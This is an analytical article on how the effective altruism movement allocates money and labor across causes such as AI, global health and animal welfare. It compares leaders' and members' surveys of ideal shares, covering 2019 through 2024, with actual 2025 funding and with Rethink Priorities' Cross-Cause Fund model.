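There is better evidence that the AI safety workforce has grown. Rough staff estimates for 115 organizations add up to the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, compared with about 400 in 2022. Of the 2025 total, about 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and related matters. The total leaves out many university researchers and includes people with no connection to effective altruism, such as staff at the European Union's AI Office, so it can't be compared directly with the 430 people in Todd's table. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI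 Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, looked at staffing within the AI companies and suggested that the people focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Career advice has also shifted toward AI. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains that the organization thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and that too few people were working on the risks. 80,000 Hours would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI and less to build the EA community. It acknowledged that other causes would become more neglected as a result, and referred people interested in those causes to groups such as Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good.

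This could affect where many future members work. According to summaries in Rethink Priorities' *Publications*, 48% of respondents in 2019 said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, more than for any other source. But the change in 2025 was smaller than the announcement might suggest. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and its advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI. It also kept its older articles and still listed other jobs, though with a higher bar for including them. In September 2026, the website's menu still listed factory farming and global health among its "core problems".

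## Surveys of the ideal split, and the gaps they imply

Todd's combined table shows roughly how the movement divided its money and labor in 2019. To judge whether that division was good, he compared it with two surveys of people invited to a small yearly gathering of the movement's leaders.

The Centre for Effective Altruism organized the gathering, called the EA Leaders Forum in 2019, and wrote that year's survey with 80,000 Hours. Of the 56 people who received the survey, 33 replied. They estimated what percentage of the community's resources should go to each cause over the next five years. On average, they gave 54% to long-term causes, 24% to near-term causes and 20% to meta work.

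The organizers renamed the event the EA Coordination Forum in 2020 and surveyed invitees again. They never officially released the results, but Todd summarized them in his 80,000 Hours article. He preferred the 2020 answers because they were newer and their categories were closer to his own. He also warned that more of the attendees came from longtermist organizations, which may have influenced the results. The table below shows his comparison and adds a column for the ratio of the two shares.

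| Cause | Ideal share (2020 survey) | Current share (2019 estimate) | Ideal divided by current |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 28% | 13% | 2.2 |
| Meta work | 23% | 17% | 1.4 |
| Global health | 9% | 30% | 0.3 |
| Biosecurity | 9% | 8% | 1.1 |
| Broad longtermism | 9% | 1% | 9 |
| Animal welfare | 8% | 12% | 0.7 |
| Other GCRs | 4% | 5% | 0.8 |
| Other near-term work | 4% | 4% | 1 |
| Other, including wild animal welfare | 4% | 2% | 2 |
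| Scientific research | 3% | 4% | 0.8 |

Near-term US policy was 5% of the current total but has no row, so the current shares add up to 96%. Excluding it from the total would raise global health's current share to 32% and hardly change the others.

### Todd's three conclusions

Todd first concluded that broad longtermism had the largest gap in proportional terms. In the 2020 survey, this category covered tackling the conditions that make catastrophes more likely and putting the long-run future on a better path in other ways. The median answer for its ideal share was 10%, and the middle half of answers ran from 5% to 14%. Yet Open Philanthropy didn't fund the area, Todd knew of no other EA donor giving it more than $1 million a year, and he thought fewer than 100 people worked on it.

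Todd considered 1% a generous estimate of the current share for preventing war between great powers. In the comments on the EA Forum copy of the 80,000 Hours article, he accepted that the share could be higher if many people in the "other GCRs" category worked on this, but he still expected it to be under 3%. At 3%, the ideal share would be three times the current one, not nine times, and a respondent who wanted only 5% would want less than a doubling. The survey supports the view that leaders wanted more of this work, but the factor of nine depends on a very small and uncertain estimate of the current share.

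Todd's second conclusion was that both the leaders and EA Forum readers wanted significantly more resources to go to AI and meta work. The AI gap is more robust, since it remains even if his price for labor was wrong by a factor of ten, while the meta gap disappears if labor is priced at $400,000 a year.

Third, Todd concluded that global health was the most over-allocated cause. It was also the main reason near-term causes had about 50% of resources when the leaders wanted about 25%. He hoped to correct this by expanding the other causes, not necessarily by spending less on global health. But he advised anyone unsure whether global health or an under-allocated area suited them better to "default away from global health".

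That advice doesn't follow from the labor figures alone. Global health received 6% of the most engaged members' labor, less than the 9% the leaders wanted for it overall. Meta work received 37%, compared with an ideal share of 23%. If the ideal split applied to people and money separately, an undecided person should have moved toward global health and away from meta work. Todd's advice makes sense only if money can make up for a shortage of committed members. This is plausible, because global health charities can easily hire outsiders, but the survey had no question about it.

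### Whether other members agreed with the leaders

Critics of the 2019 survey objected that its respondents were mostly longtermists. Six worked at Open Philanthropy and four at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied catastrophic risks. The published list of employers included two animal groups but no organization devoted to global health. One critic calculated that about half the respondents came from London organizations and 30% from the San Francisco Bay Area.

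Max Dalton, who led the Centre for Effective Altruism, largely accepted the criticism. He said a colleague had listed possible guests and three staff members had voted on each name. He thought their personal networks had probably biased the result. He also said that the Centre had a history of promoting longtermism in somewhat underhand ways, and that calling the event a "leaders forum" was probably a mistake.

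In 2020, Todd responded to the broader dispute by comparing the leaders' views with those of respondents to the 2019 EA Survey. Among people at engagement level 5, 48% chose a longtermist cause as the most important, 28% chose meta work and 24% chose a near-term cause. These figures are close to the leaders' 54%, 20% and 24%. Including level 4 lowered the longtermist figure to 43% and raised the near-term figure to 33%. Global poverty and climate change were the most popular causes at level 3. Todd concluded that the leaders' views matched those of the 1,000 to 2,000 most engaged members, and that the real divide was between this core and everyone else.

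Commenters pointed out that the core might agree because dissenters had left. Someone who cared mainly about global poverty could find the movement less welcoming as longtermism spread and stop attending events or answering surveys, but still give just as much. Todd agreed that this might be a factor.

Rethink Charity found that 42% of respondents to the 2019 survey had switched causes since joining effective altruism. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved toward the long-term future. But the survey can't measure how many people left effective altruism, because people who leave rarely fill it in.

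The engagement scale may also favor longtermists. Its top level emphasizes organizing and employment within the movement, so an equally committed person who earns money to donate to malaria charities might choose a lower level. This is probably not the whole explanation. In reply to a similar objection, David Moss, who helps run the survey, said that people who have pledged to donate through Giving What We Can also lean more toward longtermism. Moss and Schmiess found in the 2020 EA Survey that support for longtermist and meta causes again rose with engagement.

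Todd acknowledged another weakness in his comparison. The leaders divided up resources, whereas the survey respondents named their top cause. Suppose 100 people all think that AI should get 40% of resources, global health 35% and animals 25%. All 100 would name AI as their top cause, even though they want it to get only 40% of resources.

In *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, Elsey and Moss (2024) reported on a supplementary survey of about 600 members, conducted from December 2023 to January 2024. They estimated that about half of respondents gave global health their largest or joint-largest share, but its average share was only 30%. For AI, the figures were 37% and 23%.

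### From a gap to a decision

The 2019 survey defined the community's resources as the work and influence of about 1,000 highly engaged people, part of Open Philanthropy's funding, and possible gifts from other large donors. Todd's estimate of current resources was broader, because it included about $105 million a year for global health from donors other than Open Philanthropy, many of whom would not fund other causes.

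Removing that $105 million lowers global health's current share from 30% to 17%. That is still much higher than the leaders' ideal of 9%, but the gap shrinks from 21 percentage points to 8. Removing the full amount may be too much, since some of GiveWell's donors are large and some might support other causes.

If none of the $105 million from GiveWell's donors could have been redirected, no reallocation would have achieved the leaders' ideal of 9% for global health, because those donations alone made up 16% of Todd's total. To bring their share down to 9%, all other resources would have had to grow from $547 million to about $1.06 billion. A leader who wanted 9% for global health might therefore have had no objection to GiveWell's donors, and only wanted the rest of the movement to be larger.

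A gap is also weak evidence about where the next dollar should go. One commenter on the forum copy argued that donors should move money out of global health only if an additional donation elsewhere would do more good, and that neglect is a weak guide to this. The commenter also thought there was plenty of money for other causes but a shortage of great places to spend it. Suppose AI has half its ideal share, but donors have already funded every good AI proposal they received this year. An extra $1 million might then do more good in malaria prevention, even though AI needs more resources over the next five years. The extra money could help AI later if it pays for training people who start new projects.

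The average answer may also be one that no leader gave. If half the leaders wanted 5% for AI and half wanted 51%, the average would be 28%. That might be a fair compromise between the two groups, but it isn't an estimate of where more money would do the most good. At most one group can be right about that, and the average could be wrong too.

In 2024 another commenter found it odd that Todd treated a longtermist majority as the goal without asking why the movement's actual giving looked so different. About two-thirds of donations through Giving What We Can from 2020 to 2022 had gone to global health and animal welfare. The commenter took these "revealed preferences" as evidence of what members really valued, and argued that the leaders had lost much of their claim to deference after FTX collapsed.

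Actual giving is useful evidence because it costs the giver something. But choosing a career also involves sacrifice, and few of the most engaged members worked on global health. Someone could reasonably work on AI and donate to malaria charities if they thought AI lacked people more than money. The giving totals also reflect wealth, so Moskovitz and Tuna's choices affect them far more than the choices of thousands of ordinary members do.

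### Later surveys

The organizers surveyed leaders again before the 2023 event, by then called the Meta Coordination Forum. Of the 45 people surveyed, 41 replied, and 38 answered a question about whom or what the community's work should serve over the next five years. On average, they gave 47% to reducing existential risk from AI, 14% to humans in the near term, 12% to animals in the near term and 12% to reducing risks from pandemics. Existential risks are those that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future.

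Respondents wanted 28% of resources to go to AI in 2020, 47% in 2023 and 27% in 2024, but the 2023 figure isn't directly comparable with the others because that year's question had no category for meta work. The 2023 survey asked about meta work separately, and respondents wanted 68% of resources to go to direct work and the rest to community building, field building and comparing causes. A program that recruits AI safety researchers would therefore count toward AI's 47%, although in 2020 it might have counted as meta. If meta work served each cause in proportion, direct work on AI would get 68% of 47%, or about 32%. The remaining difference from 27% could easily be chance, because there were so few respondents and they disagreed widely.

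Rethink Priorities asked the 25 respondents at the 2024 forum how the community should divide its money among specific causes. AI received 27%, global health 16%, farm animals 15%, community building 10% and biosecurity 8%. Individual answers ranged from about 5% to 45% for AI and about 5% to 40% for global health. AI's share was similar to its share in 2019, while the shares for global health and farm animals were about 1.5 times as large as in 2019.

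Respondents to a broader question in the same survey gave 45% to longtermist causes, 24% to near-term work for animals and 23% to near-term work for humans. In 2023, the longtermist categories totaled about 74%. Some of this difference may also come from the questions, because people who divide 100 points tend to spread them over the categories they see, and four of the six categories in 2023 were longtermist, compared with one of the three main categories in 2024. The guests differed as well, because the organizers chose the 2024 guests with a focus on the movement's branding and funding, so the results don't show that the same people changed their minds.

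The organizers don't appear to have published a leaders' survey for 2025 or 2026.

The wider membership has now answered similar questions. In the supplementary survey, members gave 30% to global health, 23% to AI, 19% to farm animals, 16% to other existential risks, 5% to wild animals and 7% to other causes. The 2024 EA Survey asked roughly 1,850 people to divide resources among broader categories. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that they gave 35% to longtermist causes, 37% to near-term work for humans, 24% to near-term work for animals and 10% to other causes. These shares total 106% because the researchers averaged each category over only the people who answered it.

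Highly engaged respondents gave 39% to longtermist causes, 30% to near-term work for humans and 26% to near-term work for animals. Near-term causes therefore received more than half, compared with about 31% of everything outside meta work in the 2020 leaders' survey. The four years between the surveys and their different categories could explain part of the gap. But the gap still weakens Todd's case that the leaders represented the most engaged members, which he had based on their top causes.

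### The gaps with 2025 money

A fundraiser at Senterra Funders, a group of donors to farm animal causes, repeated Todd's comparison for animal advocacy. The fundraiser found that members and leaders wanted 18% to 24% of resources to go to animals, but they received only about 7% of the money in 2025. Moore's estimate of 2025 giving, which covers more donors, implies 7% to 10%. The table below compares his estimates with the 2024 surveys.

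| Broad cause | Share of 2025 money | Leaders' ideal, 2024 | EA Survey ideal, 2024 | Highly engaged members' ideal, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist, including GCRs | about 30% | 45% | 35% | 39% |
| Near-term, humans (money: global health only) | about 50% | 23% | 37% | 30% |
| Near-term, animals | 7% to 10% | 24% | 24% | 26% |

In Todd's table, animal welfare had more than its ideal share. Its ideal share is now about two and a half to three and a half times its share of the money, the largest proportional gap of these three causes. Its share of the money has probably fallen since 2019, and the leaders surveyed in 2024 wanted much more for it than those surveyed in 2020. The gap remains even if GiveWell's donors are excluded, since Coefficient Giving alone gave only about 10% of its money to animals in 2025.

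The AI gap has narrowed greatly. AI received an estimated 18% to 25% of the money in 2025, close to the 27% that leaders considered ideal and the 23% that members did. Coefficient Giving's much larger commitments in 2026 may have raised AI's share above both figures.

These comparisons leave out labor, for which recent data are limited. Moss gave the fundraiser figures from about 630 respondents to the 2024 EA Survey who worked for an EA organization or did other direct work. AI accounted for 27% of their answers, compared with 18% in Todd's 2019 table. Movement building accounted for 20% (15% in Todd's table), global health for 12% (6%), and animal welfare for 12% (10%). However, Todd's table covered everyone at level 5, including people with other jobs. Adding labor would probably narrow the animal gap somewhat but not close it.

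The fundraiser suggested that members had heard "AI is the most pressing problem" so often that they overlooked animals. A commenter replied that this couldn't be the main explanation, because AI also had less money than survey respondents wanted. Only global health had more. Another commenter's explanation, that the people who answer surveys control little of the money, is simpler and fits the figures better. Coefficient Giving supplied about two-thirds of the dollars in the fundraiser's data, and GiveWell attracts many donors who may have no connection to the movement.

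The estimate for broad longtermism is much harder to update. Leaders still wanted about 9% in 2023 for improving the long-term future by means other than reducing existential risk, although that category also included some research comparing causes. No one appears to have published a count of the money broad longtermism has received since 2021, and Moore's estimate has no separate line for it. The available evidence suggests that its funding remains small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund once supported a wider range of work, including policy unrelated to AI or biosecurity, but now gives mostly to AI. The neglected causes that leaders suggested in the 2023 survey included international relations and how to govern a world with very advanced AI. Work on governing such a world could count as broad longtermism or as AI, so even a careful count would depend on how that work was classified.

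### Modeling the split instead of polling for it

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses an explicit model to divide donations among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. The organization estimated that only 2% of the movement's work on setting priorities in 2025 involved comparing specific opportunities across causes. Most of the rest was a search for the best options within a single cause.

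The model starts with estimates of what several grantmaking funds achieve, such as years of human life saved or years of chicken suffering averted. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, it converts these into a common unit under several "worldviews", which are sets of assumptions about matters such as the moral importance of animals, the value of distant future effects and how much risk to accept. Rethink Priorities assigns a probability to each worldview and combines their recommendations in six different ways, because philosophers don't agree on one method. The model then allocates an imaginary $200 million in steps of $2 million. Whenever a fund receives money, the model lowers the estimated value of giving it more.

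This approach directly addresses where the next dollar should go, which the leaders' surveys didn't. It also lets a critic alter one assumption and see how the split changes. But people still have to choose the assumptions, and Rethink Priorities acknowledges that small changes in how it divides extinction risk among AI, pandemics and nuclear war can shift large parts of the allocation.

One commenter worried that the researchers' backgrounds leaned toward animal welfare and GCRs, a concern critics had also raised about the guests at the Leaders Forum. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities disputed that description of the team and asked critics to identify specific inputs they thought were wrong. Critics can do this because the assumptions are published, though few donors will have time to check them.

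In the fund's first round, Rethink Priorities distributed just over $700,000, less than a thousandth of what the movement gives in a year. The model doesn't yet cover meta work, and Rethink Priorities is still studying whether the model can include efforts to protect democracy, one of the few candidates close to broad longtermism.
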